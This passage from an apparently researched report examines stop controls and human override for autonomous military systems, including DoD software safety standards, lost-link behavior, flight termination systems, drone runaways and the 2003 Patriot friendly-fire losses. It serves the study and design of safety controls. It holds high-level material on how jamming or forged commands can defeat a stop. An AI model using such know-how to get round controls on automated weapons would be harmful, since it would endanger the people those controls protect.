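The calculation above assumes engineers can estimate the stop's failure rate. For a relay, they can test many copies and count failures. The Department of Defense standard calls this estimate "difficult at best" for a single software function, because software is usually written for one application and its record elsewhere predicts little. The standard therefore bases the amount of analysis and testing on the hazard's severity and how much control the software has over dangerous hardware.

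| Software control category | What the software does | Example on the patrol boat | Work required if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way for anything else to detect a fault and intervene | Throttle software with no separate cutoff | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent protections to act, or displays a warning that needs an immediate response | Throttle software with a separate cutoff; the runaway alarm on the sailor's screen | Same as category 1 |
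| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent protections | Software that requests an engine start, which a sailor confirms, backed by two cutoffs | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs the operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A display of long-term engine wear | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
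| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor carries safety information | A log of fuel purchases | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category |

In the standard, unlike in Directive 3000.09, "autonomous" describes software whose failures nothing else can catch. An ordinary throttle controller on an unarmed boat can therefore be in category 1.

Adding a stop control can move the throttle software from category 1 to category 2, but both categories require the same work for a hazard that can kill, so a program can't reduce its code analysis by citing the operator's override. The sailor's alarm needs the same scrutiny as the throttle, because a frozen or late display would leave her unaware of the runaway. Milder hazards require less work, and category 2 software whose worst failure is Negligible needs only safety-specific testing.

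If a program skips the work required for its most critical software, the gap counts as a High risk under the standard. The program manager must then document a choice between paying for the work and seeking formal acceptance of the risk. An engineer cannot insist on the code analysis, but she has some protection against a quiet decision to drop it because the omission has to appear in the record.

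### The precepts for uncrewed systems

The standard applies to trucks and radars as well as drones, so it has little detail on matters such as lost radio links. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which replaced a 2007 edition, contains more specific advice. It has 36 short rules, or *precepts*: nine on running a program, twelve on operating a system and fifteen on designing one.

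An operational precept gives the operator the "ability to abort the mission", but only "if appropriate and feasible". The matching design precept calls for "an abort function that transitions the system to a safe state", without that qualification. The explanatory notes recommend keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command pathway, so that one fault does not disable both.

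The guide defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable for what the system is doing and where, so "weapons armed" is unsafe in a warehouse but can be safe during an engagement. Engineers must therefore name a safe state for each phase of the patrol boat's use: under tow, in transit, in formation and during an attack. Operators should treat the boat as "unsafe until a safe state can be verified", so a halted boat returning from beyond radio range remains suspect until someone confirms that its weapon is disarmed.

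If the boat loses its control link, the notes to one programmatic precept call for it to enter a "predetermined safe (or acceptable risk) state" while it tries to reconnect. One example is a ground vehicle that loses communications, keeps rolling downhill and hits someone. Another precept is that designers should "prevent unintended release and/or initiation and firing" of weapons. Its notes recommend that firing require at least two separate, validated messages in the right order, each from a separate action by whoever or whatever controls the system. A single stray command like the one that started the engine in the California harbor then could not fire a missile.

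Some of the advice conflicts. Under one precept's notes, the machine must never override a human request to regain control, but under another's, it must reject commands that break its predefined rules. If the sailor orders the boat across its geofence to escape an attack, it should obey under the first precept but refuse and alert her under the second. A program has to decide in advance which protections an operator may switch off, and document that decision separately from the command that stops the boat.

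The precept on reused parts applies to a scout boat that acquires a weapon. A halt command that was adequate when the boat carried only cameras needs to be reassessed once it carries missiles. The Department of Defense guide cites the first Ariane 5 rocket, which self-destructed 40 seconds into its flight in 1996 after software from the Ariane 4 failed. The software had worked on the older rocket, and its function was not needed in flight.

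The precepts are not binding by themselves; they use "should" and do not dictate particular designs. But programs are expected to record any departure from a precept and give an engineering reason for it, and the official who accepts risk is expected to approve any risk the departure adds. An engineer whose program has left out the abort function can therefore ask for the written reason, though the guide gives her no way to compel an answer. A precept becomes enforceable against a supplier when the program writes it into the contract.

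### Where learned software strains the method

Software trained on examples, such as the part of the boat that recognizes vessels in camera images, is the hardest to fit into this method. The most demanding category of analysis includes reading the code, but a vessel recognizer's code mostly describes arithmetic. Its behavior depends on a very large number of values set during training, so an engineer could read every line without finding out when the software will mistake a fishing boat for an attack craft.

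The Department of Defense guide acknowledges much of this. Machine-learned functions may have no software specification to check against, and a finite set of tests may not reveal every outcome. In 2021 the guide concluded that existing analysis and testing were sufficient for the time being but would probably become inadequate, which could leave programs unable to certify their software. AI has changed a great deal since then, so that conclusion deserves less weight now.

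One response is to assume that the learned software will fail instead of estimating how often. If a runaway is certain to happen once in the boat's life, a stop that fails 3% of the time leaves a 0.03 probability of a mishap, which is rated High. To bring the rating down to Serious, the stop would have to fail less than once in a thousand attempts. Two independent stops that each fail 3% of the time would also meet that threshold, since 0.03 × 0.03 is 0.0009, but this multiplication isn't valid if both depend on the same antenna.

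The standard's appendix offers a cruder approach that needs no failure rate. It rates a software defect by how many independent protections remain to prevent it from causing a severe mishap: High if there are none, Serious if there is one, and Medium if there are two. This suits learned software better than a made-up probability. But it counts a human action as equal to an interlock, even though the same standard ranks training last among its safety measures. Each protection also counts either fully or not at all, so engineers must decide whether to count a cutoff that fails 40% of the time under jamming.

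The guide mainly proposes placing *deterministic checkpoints* around unpredictable learned software. At each checkpoint, a person or a simple, fully testable program reviews the software's planned actions and can block them. On the patrol boat, a checkpoint program could compare each planned course with a speed limit and a permitted area. Engineers can analyze and test this program with ordinary methods, even if they don't trust the software it supervises.

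These checkpoints work well against a runaway because speed and position are easy to measure. Like the directive's limits on area and time, they do little against a mistaken target. A checking program that could tell whether the vessel ahead is hostile would probably need learned software of its own. The remaining option is a human check, which depends on whether the sailor has the time and information to judge.

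Learning also affects how long test results stay valid. If the boat keeps learning at sea, its behavior may drift from what the testers saw, and two boats of the same model may behave differently. The precepts therefore call for a way to switch learning off, and for new behavior not to affect safety functions until someone has validated it. The same problem arises when a supplier retrains the software ashore and sends out an update. Keeping the stop control outside the learned software helps, because tests of the stop then keep some of their value when the recognizer changes.

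### A bad requirement and a better one

The analysis ends in a sentence or two that a supplier must satisfy. Here is a bad version:

> The operator shall be able to override the system at all times.

The requirement for an override "at all times" doesn't specify the kind of override, a time limit, a failure rate or a safe state, and it doesn't cover jamming. One tester could halt the boat once in calm water and record a pass, while another could record a failure because the boat took eight seconds to stop. Both would have a reasonable case, and no trial could prove that the override works at all times.

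A better version for the boat in transit might read:

> When the operator sends the stop command, the boat shall disarm its weapon and cut propeller thrust within 2 seconds on a clear link and within 12 seconds under the jamming described in the threat specification. It shall succeed in more than 95% of attempts in each condition. If the boat receives no valid message from the operator for 10 seconds, it shall disarm its weapon and cut thrust without a command. The stop shall work even if the navigation software has crashed. The boat shall report its weapon and engine status to the operator whenever a link is available.

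Testers can check each part of the requirement. They can put sensors on the firing circuit and the propeller shaft, send the command, and time the response. They can repeat the runs with a jammer at the specified strength, crash the navigation computer, and disconnect the antenna to see whether the boat stops by itself. They can also compare the status on the sailor's screen with the sensor readings.

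The 5% limit comes from the risk calculation, and it determines how many runs the testers need. To show with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than 5% of the time, they need 59 successes in a row, or 93 runs with no more than one failure, in each condition. A boat that fails to stop on command twice in forty runs has an observed failure rate of exactly 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. The standard is also hard on suppliers, because a stop control with a true failure rate of 3% would get through 59 runs without a failure only about one time in six.

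The program should acknowledge the requirement's drawbacks and gaps. An enemy can stop the boat by jamming it for ten seconds, which a commander may find unacceptable in combat. At 30 knots the boat covers about 185 meters in 12 seconds. That distance may be acceptable in open water but is far too long beside a support boat, so towing still requires a disconnected engine. A boat in formation needs a separate requirement because a sudden stop could cause a collision.

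Because the numbers are written down, the engineer can show the effect of changing them. If the supplier asks to relax the limit from 5% to 10%, the probability of a mishap could rise to 0.002, and the boat's risk would move from Serious to High. The program manager may still want the change, but it would then need the signature required for a High risk.

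## How stop controls work inside the machine, and how they fail

A requirement to stop within two seconds applies to the whole chain of equipment, from the sailor's switch to the circuit that drives the propeller. The command gets through only if every part works.

### From the switch to the propeller

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's switch | The sailor picks a boat and sends the stop command | The console has frozen, or she has picked the wrong boat |
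| Radio link | The signal reaches the boat | Jamming, distance or a hill blocks it |
| Receiver | It recognizes a genuine command | It has lost power, or its encryption key is out of date and it rejects the command |
| Controller | It turns the message into an electrical signal | The software has crashed, or has recorded the wrong operating mode and treats the command as invalid |
| Engine and weapon circuits | A relay opens, thrust ends and the weapon disarms | The relay's contacts have welded shut |
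| Return link | The boat reports its new state | The report is lost, or shows what the sailor ordered instead of what the boat did |

If each of the first five steps fails six times in a thousand, together they lose about 3% of stop commands (1 − 0.994⁵), the failure rate in the earlier risk calculation. A perfect radio would only reduce that to 2.4%. For the whole chain to fail only once in a thousand attempts, each step could fail no more than once in 5,000.

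Safeguards against accidental stops add another way for a stop control to fail. The Department of Defense guide on uncrewed systems gives the example of a kill switch that requires two actions in a fixed order. This prevents a sailor from halting the boat by bumping the console, but the boat also won't stop if a sailor in a hurry forgets the second action.

The boat can stop without the return link, but the sailor can't tell whether it has. In July 2011 a Predator drone carrying a Hellfire missile lost its return link in Afghanistan, and the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* could only presume that it had crashed. An operator who loses the return link will probably resend her commands, so engineers also have to decide how long an undelivered command stays valid. An order to fire could be disastrous if it arrives late, though a stop command that arrives two minutes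 late may do little harm.

### Stops that need no command

Engineers can build the last step of a stop control in two ways. In one, the stop needs power to act, for example to fire a charge or open a valve. In the other, the engine runs only while a relay receives a steady current, and the stop removes the current. The second design handles damage better because a cut wire or dead battery also stops the engine, but it produces more unwanted stops because a loose connector can stop the engine too.

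A *watchdog timer* applies the second design to software. The boat's computer sends a regular pulse to a small separate circuit, which cuts the engine if the pulses stop. Another timer can monitor the radio link, like the ten-second rule in the better requirement above. These timers detect only a missing signal, so if the navigation program freezes while another program on the same computer keeps sending the pulse, the engine keeps running.

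How a timer resets also matters. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025) sets common rules for American test ranges. Under the standard, a single valid command resets the link timer to zero on one type of receiver. If the patrol boat followed the same rule, its ten-second timer would never run out as long as one message arrived every nine seconds, even though the sailor could barely control the boat.

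Geographic limits work by comparing the boat's position with a stored boundary. A boat that covers 185 meters while stopping must start stopping at least that far inside the line, plus a margin for position error. Spoofing can defeat the check, especially if one satellite receiver serves both navigation and the boundary check. For systems that end a flight automatically, the Range Commanders Council requires at least two independent tracking sources. Time limits can fail if the clock restarts when the computer reboots, which could give the boat another four hours.

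Interlocks keep a dangerous function off until several conditions are true. The Department of Defense guide recommends at least two independent safety features on a weapon, each able to prevent firing by itself. One might be a switch that closes only under the acceleration of launch, which no software message can imitate. The guide also recommends isolating the weapon from the platform's power until the operator intends to fire, and preventing AI from defeating the arming safeguards. SAE, an engineering standards body, bases its guidance for armed uncrewed systems on experience with crewed aircraft. That experience needs some adjustment, because an uncrewed design has to replace the protection of a pilot who can notice a fault and intervene.

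Automatic controls can also work as designed and leave the vehicle in a bad state. In one of the guide's examples, an uncrewed sea craft detected that its steering cable had snapped and entered its preset safe state, which was to spin until it ran out of gas. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

### The aerostat without batteries

JLENS was an Army radar system that hung from tethered balloons, or *aerostats*, and watched for cruise missiles. On October 28, 2015, one of the balloons broke loose from Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, where its trailing tether cut power to 35,000 residents. The balloon carried an automatic device that should have deflated it and brought it down within two miles.

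The accident began with a failed air-pressure sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army’s runaway blimp in 2015* (2016). Fans that should have kept the aerostat in shape did not start, the aerostat turned side-on to the wind, and gusts of up to 69 mph bent its tail fins. The strain then broke the tether. The last protection also failed. "The lack of batteries prevented the automatic rapid deflation device from deploying," a military spokesman confirmed.

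The tether also carried the aerostat's electricity, so when it broke, the deflation device lost its main power supply just when it was needed. Only the missing batteries could have powered it then. The emergency blowers, which kept the aerostat inflated, apparently did have batteries. A redacted page of the U.S. Army's *Limited Use Safety Accident Investigation Report* (2017) describes them running on three battery units and still working in the last pictures of the aerostat.

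The Army had reason to take a breakaway seriously. In March 2002 an Air Force aerostat had snapped its tether in Texas and drifted more than 300 miles, damaging power lines, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aerostat accident report released* (2002). DSIAC, a defense information center, reported that the JLENS investigators blamed a combination of design, human error and procedures. Both Army and contractor staff managed the aerostats, and military officials declined to say who should have installed the batteries. A test with the tether's power switched off would probably have revealed the missing batteries before launch.

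### Calling off a munition in its dive

A *wave-off* is a command that makes a loitering munition abandon its attack. The munition has to receive the command, pull out of its dive, and either circle again or fly somewhere it can do no harm. Past a certain point in the dive, it no longer has room to turn.

Suppose a munition dives at 60 meters per second, a wave-off command takes one second to arrive, and the munition needs 180 meters to turn away. The operator must send the command while the munition is at least 240 meters from the target, or four seconds before impact. The specification should state this distance, because a promise of wave-off "until impact" would be false. The radio link may also get worse during the dive as buildings or hills come between the munition and the operator.

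Pentagon officials softened their guidance on aborts as they revised it. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, an Army official's presentation (Fornoff, 2018), listed a rule that the operator "must have the ability to abort/terminate/kill the mission". The guide published in 2021 changed "must" to "should" and added "if appropriate and feasible". Like the qualifiers in Senator Kelly's bill, the added phrase gives a supplier grounds for leaving out an abort receiver.

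A successful wave-off leaves a live explosive in the air with limited fuel. The munition may then need to disarm or destroy itself, and the Department of Defense guide recommends doing this without damaging friendly systems or leaving unexploded ordnance.

### When contact is lost

Designers have five main choices for what an uncrewed system does when its link fails.

| Lost-link behavior | When it suits | Main danger |
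|---|---|---|
| Return | The route home is clear and navigation works | It can bring a damaged or armed system toward friendly people |
| Loiter | The link is likely to come back | Fuel runs out, so this only postpones the decision |
| Land or stop | The area is empty | The system becomes an obstacle, or the enemy captures it |
| Continue | The mission is harmless, or someone has already approved the target | Nobody can recall it |
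| Self-neutralize | Capture or a stray attack would be worse than losing the system | A brief fault destroys a working system |

The best response to a lost link changes during a mission, so a system may need several. Designers also have to decide what happens if contact returns. The Department of Defense guide describes a drone that loses its link just after receiving an order to fire. Once contact resumes, the drone and its weapons should go to the state the operator planned or expects, so that they don't unexpectedly carry out the old order.

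Lost-link behavior can fail. The Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound uncrewed helicopter, was programmed to return to base if it lost contact with its operators. On August 2, 2010, operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with one about 75 minutes after takeoff, and it veered northwest, away from the base, FlightGlobal reported. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington. A Navy spokesman said the return "did not happen as planned," according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

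The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, which took about 20 minutes according to CBS News and about 30 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*. The Navy blamed software for both the loss of control and the drone's failure to return. One fault may have caused both, although the Navy's public statements don't establish that. The Register's *Robot kill-chopper goes rogue above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that an operator's action had also contributed. A program that had saved money on ground equipment would not have had the second station, which was the stop control that worked.

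A year earlier, a crewed aircraft had to bring down an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone after both its control link and its lost-link behavior failed. On September 13, 2009, controllers lost control of the Reaper during a combat mission, and it held a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) says the crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area. The Reaper hit a mountainside, and no civilian injuries were reported.

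According to leaked Pentagon documents, reported by the New York Times and summarized in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, an F-15E fighter destroyed the engine with a missile as the drone neared Tajikistan. The controller then regained control at the last minute and crashed the drone on purpose. The missile strike was in effect an external stop control. It did not depend on the Reaper's receiver or software, but it required a fighter within reach and empty ground below. By contrast, when a Reaper was leaking fuel over Africa in 2020, its crew still had a working link and chose to crash it themselves, according to Stars and Stripes' *‘Catastrophic’ fuel leak forced Air Force to down costly drone over Africa* (2021).

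A Predator lost contact in May 2009 and never returned to base, and searchers found no crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). The same thing happened to another in September 2017, and a U.S. Air Force investigation could not determine why the link had failed. A third, carrying a Hellfire missile, crashed after losing contact in April 2009, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). These cases show that lost-link behavior can fail, but not how often, because a drone that loses its link and flies home produces no accident report.

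### Flight termination systems

Engineers build a flight termination system to work when the rest of the vehicle has failed. RCC 319, the standard for these systems, applies to American test and launch ranges, and only where a range's safety office decides a vehicle needs one. It does not require a program to keep the system on a weapon that enters service.

The receiver must accept an arm command before it will accept a terminate command, and its output normally goes straight to the arming device instead of through the flight computer. Termination cannot be undone. It ends thrust and keeps the vehicle or its debris out of protected areas. For a drone, moving the control surfaces to make the aircraft fall out of controlled flight may be better than using explosives.

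The termination system must keep working when another vehicle system fails, so it has its own main power source. In general, no single failure may disable it either, so designers duplicate the important parts, place the duplicates well apart and give each set its own battery and cables. The rules are looser for a drone with an autopilot, where one independent channel and the ordinary control link count as two channels. The independent channel has priority, and the ordinary link must not be able to override it.

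A device that needs power to act must act before the power runs out. In the standard's example, an onboard termination computer can survive a power dip of one millisecond, so the fail-safe triggers after half a millisecond.

A system with two receivers can be set to end the flight when either one detects a lost link, or only when both do. Suppose each receiver wrongly detects a lost link on 1% of flights and misses a real loss 3% of the time. If either can end the flight, about 2% of flights end needlessly, but the system misses only 0.09% of real losses. If both must agree, needless terminations fall to 0.01% of flights, but the system misses nearly 6% of real losses. These figures assume the receivers fail independently.

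RCC 319 allows a version of the second arrangement, in which each receiver sends the other an inhibit signal while its own link seems good. A receiver that detects a loss of power or signal stops sending the inhibit signal, so it can't prevent the other from acting. The arrangement applies only to automatic terminations and must never block one that a person has ordered.

Range safety staff operate the termination console, and the program that owns the vehicle needs their approval to activate the system. The people who can end the flight therefore have less need for it to succeed than the program does. On the patrol boat, by contrast, the sailor trying to complete the mission also holds the stop switch.

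### How many tests it takes to show 0.999

RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure for civil launches. To demonstrate that by testing alone, engineers need enough trials that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would be unlikely to pass by luck. It would get through *n* trials without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ. Setting that at no more than 0.05 gives

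n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

so the engineers need 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in total.

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

Good systems often fail this test, as they do the 59-run test. A system that fails once in 2,000 attempts would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time.

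No program can destroy 2,995 missiles to test a termination system. The Range Commanders Council therefore treats the target as met if the program follows the standard's design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight. This is a sensible use of experience, but the resulting 0.999 is a predicted success rate, not an observed one. It also depends on people following the rules when the system is used. Thousands of successful component tests would not have helped JLENS, because its deflation device was missing a component.

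The patrol boat is easier to test because a stop command doesn't destroy it. At five minutes per attempt, 2,995 stops would take about 250 hours, or 31 eight-hour days. That is expensive but possible, but the result would apply only to the conditions tested. Three thousand stops in calm water would be little evidence of how a jammed boat would stop in a storm, so the program would need to repeat the series for each condition in which it claimed 0.999 reliability.

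### Two channels with a shared weakness

Adding a second stop channel looks like an easier way to achieve high reliability. As calculated earlier, two independent channels that each fail 3% of the time fail together 0.09% of the time. That is just within the 0.1% limit for a reliability of 0.999, but the figure is an estimate and has not been demonstrated at 95% confidence.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a dead battery or a common software error. The shared cause accounts for 0.3% of attempts, and the remaining 2.7% of failures in each channel are independent:

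0.003 + 0.027² ≈ 0.0037, or 0.37%

The pair now fails about four times as often and misses the target. It would stay within 0.1% only if no more than about one failure in 280 came from a shared cause. Adding a third identical channel would cut the total failure rate only from 0.37% to 0.30% if the shared cause disabled that channel too. It would usually be better to spend the money on making the second channel different, with its own battery, antenna and software.

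A single fault can disable duplicated equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Predator over Afghanistan lost its engine when one failed ignition cable disabled both ignition circuits. The crew could not restart the engine and deliberately crashed the drone on an unpopulated mountainside. A reviewer of a stop control therefore needs to check what its channels have in common as well as how many there are.

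### Jamming, hijacking and recall

On a test range, nobody is trying to block the stop command. RCC 319 suggests that an automatic termination might wait until a vehicle has lost both its ordinary control link and its independent one. In combat, a single jammer could block both links, so the enemy would have an easy defense against any weapon that ended its mission when it lost them.

The alternative is a weapon that continues without contact, as earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could once an operator had chosen the target. Jamming then doesn't protect the target, but nobody can call off a mistaken attack. If an operator with a working link would call off 2% of attacks, a weapon that aborts on losing contact gives up 49 sound attacks for each one the operator would have stopped. In a crowded strait where the operator would call off 10%, it gives up nine for each one stopped. This ratio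 doesn't depend on how often the enemy jams, so a commander could reasonably choose to continue in open water and abort near fishing boats. More jamming does increase the total number of lost attacks, and an enemy who learns that jamming works will jam more often.

An enemy could also hijack the stop control by forging a command, and the damage would depend on the boat's safe state. If the command makes the boat drift, the enemy may capture it, and if the command makes the boat destroy itself, the enemy can sink it by radio. A single message that halts a whole group is useful when the group's software malfunctions, but it is also the most valuable message for an enemy to forge. Requiring a separate code for each boat could limit that risk, but the sailor would then need longer to stop them all.

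Under the Department of Defense guide, a weapon with unexpected communications trouble should not select and attack targets that no operator has approved, and earlier approvals should expire after a time that suits the mission. The armed patrol boat could therefore return home if it lost contact before the sailor had approved a target, and finish an approved attack only if the approval was less than, say, 30 seconds old. A vessel moving at 20 knots covers about 310 meters in that time, so the software would also have to check that it was still following the vessel she had approved.

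## Whether operators can use an override in time

Even if every link in the chain works, a stop command is useless if the operator sends it too late. The operator has to notice that something is happening, understand what it is, decide to intervene, and act, and then the machine has to respond. The override works only if all five stages fit within the time available.

### Adding up the seconds

A missile flying at 300 meters a second reaches a ship about 33 seconds after the ship detects it at 10 kilometers. Suppose the ship's defensive software detects a friendly jet approaching at that speed and mistakes it for a missile. A supervising sailor can cancel the launch. The averages below are invented.

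| Stage | What happens | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The sailor sees the alarm | 5 seconds |
| Understanding | She checks other information and finds that the target may be friendly | 8 seconds |
| Deciding | She weighs the danger of holding fire | 4 seconds |
| Acting | She finds and presses the right control | 2 seconds |
| Machine response | The system cancels the launch | 1 second |

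The total is 20 seconds, which seems to leave 13 to spare. But the ship can't wait until a missile is about to hit it. If the interceptor averages 600 meters a second and has to meet the missile at least 2 kilometers away, the latest useful launch time is

(10,000 − 2,000) ÷ 300 − 2,000 ÷ 600 ≈ 23 seconds after detection.

Designers may not want the software to wait that long either. If it fires five seconds after detection, the interceptor meets the target at about 14 seconds, which leaves the ship almost nine seconds to launch another if the first misses. Firing early improves the ship's defense against real missiles but leaves the sailor almost no chance to save the jet.

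Her average time also hides a lot of variation. Suppose her times follow a bell curve around 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 5.5 seconds. (Real reaction times usually include more very slow responses than a bell curve allows.)

| How the system behaves | Her deadline after detection | Chance she stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at 5 seconds, and nobody can recall the interceptor | 5 seconds | Under 1% |
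| Fires at 5 seconds, but accepts an abort in flight | 14 seconds | About 15% |
| Waits until the last useful moment | 23 seconds | About 73% |

The same sailor with the same switch can therefore be nearly useless or fairly effective, depending on when the software fires. She would need about 29 seconds to succeed 95% of the time, which she would have if the ship detected the target at 11.7 kilometers instead of 10. Improving the radar may therefore increase her chance of overriding the software in time more than improving the switch would.

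A gun firing 75 rounds a second fires 225 rounds if the operator takes three seconds to stop it, and 150 if they take two. Even three seconds is optimistic, because it assumes that the operator is already watching and recognizes the mistake almost at once. An automatic burst limit restricts the damage more reliably than the operator's override. If the gun stops after 60 rounds and waits for permission to continue, the burst ends in 0.8 seconds, before the operator could have reacted.

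A sailor supervising the armed patrol boat has more time. An attack craft doing 40 knots takes more than three minutes to close from 5 kilometers to 1 kilometer, so a sailor who needs 20 seconds to examine it can check it again. If ten craft approach together and she examines them one at a time, she needs 200 seconds and runs out of time on the last one. An override that works well in a trial against one target may therefore fail in the kind of attack the navy bought the boat to counter.

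### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, is the best-documented case of operators failing to stop a fast automated weapon. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the engineering psychologist John Hawley, draws on his more than 35 years of work for the Army on Patriot and similar systems. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort the interceptor after launch.

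Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and the software is more likely to misidentify something. The mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode.

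That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of the response. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. By Hawley's account, the Army came home overconfident, relied more on the automatic mode, and used less experienced crews with less training. In 1992 he summarized the known dangers in an unpublished paper, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

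During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, though it could also defend itself against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight successes and one probable success, and no missile caused damage or loss of life. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft.

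One was a British Tornado, which the system classified as an anti-radiation missile. The rules allowed the crew to fire on it in self-defense. Afterward, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers put on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who was supervising several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. Either he didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, or he forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, it switched on its own seeker and found and destroyed a US Navy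 F-18 instead.

The two shootdowns killed three aircrew. In a third incident, the crew of a US fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and attacked it. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which then bombed a radar. All three incidents took place in March and April 2003.

Keeping the launchers on standby was a sensible stop control, but the procedure for taking them off standby was poor. Launchers on standby could not fire, even if the software misidentified a target. The director thought "ready" meant "prepare", but in automatic mode it amounted to "fire". More time would have helped him only if he had used it to check the mode. He might have caught the mistake if a screen had shown which launcher would fire once it was ready, and at what, or if firing had required a separate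 command.

An Army board of inquiry later found that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, and it recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18. The abort option was of little use to operators whose displays had shown an incoming ballistic missile.

### More control, or less confidence in it

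The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. First, the electronic system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, Patriot was weakly connected to other air defense systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the campaign had about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

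The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, through changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley agrees about the causes but is much less hopeful about the remedy. He thinks people are very poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in on the rare occasion when it isn't. In many respects, he thinks, it is unreasonable to ask them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He argues that if the crew is inadequately trained, the system is fully automatic in practice.

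These positions are closer than they look, because the board wanted operators involved in major system actions, which could mean approving a launch, while Hawley's strongest evidence concerns watching for a bad one. But requiring approval has its own risk, which became clear soon after the F-18 loss. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorization, and Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

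The Army also added oversight to engagement decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Trainees now practice situations like those of 2003 and learn to question how the system has classified a target. But the training did not become substantially longer, and crews still left their posts before becoming fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 continued to occur in operational tests of new software, especially when a test departed from its script. Hawley's account suggests the changes helped crews most with problems they had already met.

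### Why operators follow the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. The Army suspected something like it in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defense artillery, requested a study of the Patriot crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation". He asked the researchers how to establish vigilance after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

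This trust is partly reasonable, because a crew that has watched the software classify thousands of aircraft correctly has evidence that it works. But that record is little help in judging how far to trust an alarm. The Defense Science Board points out that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights and that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose there were two million observations and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million. It would be right 99.9999% of the time and would still produce two false targets. If it also flagged nine real missiles, two of its eleven alarms, or 18%, would be false.

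That matches the number of wrongful engagements in 2003, though the real error rate is unknown and crews may have seen other false alarms that they didn't act on. A crew that knew the 18% figure would have good reason to check each alarm, but not to reject all eleven, which would have spared the two aircraft and let nine ballistic missiles through. To do better than the software, the crew needs information the software lacks or hasn't used, such as a flight schedule or another radar's track. Patriot crews in 2003 had poor identification equipment and weak links to other units, so even a skeptical crew might not have known which alarms to reject.

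The Patriot losses can't show how much of the failure was automation bias, because a crew that follows a wrong alarm may be trusting the machine too much or may have nothing better to go on. An experiment can separate the two by giving similar operators the same targets and the same outside information, with some working alone and others receiving a software recommendation that is sometimes wrong. If operators working alone identify 80% of the difficult targets correctly, but only 60% when the software gives the wrong answer, the 20-point drop measures the bias. Researchers also have to measure how much the software helps when it is right, because operators who ignore it would show no bias but might still do worse overall.

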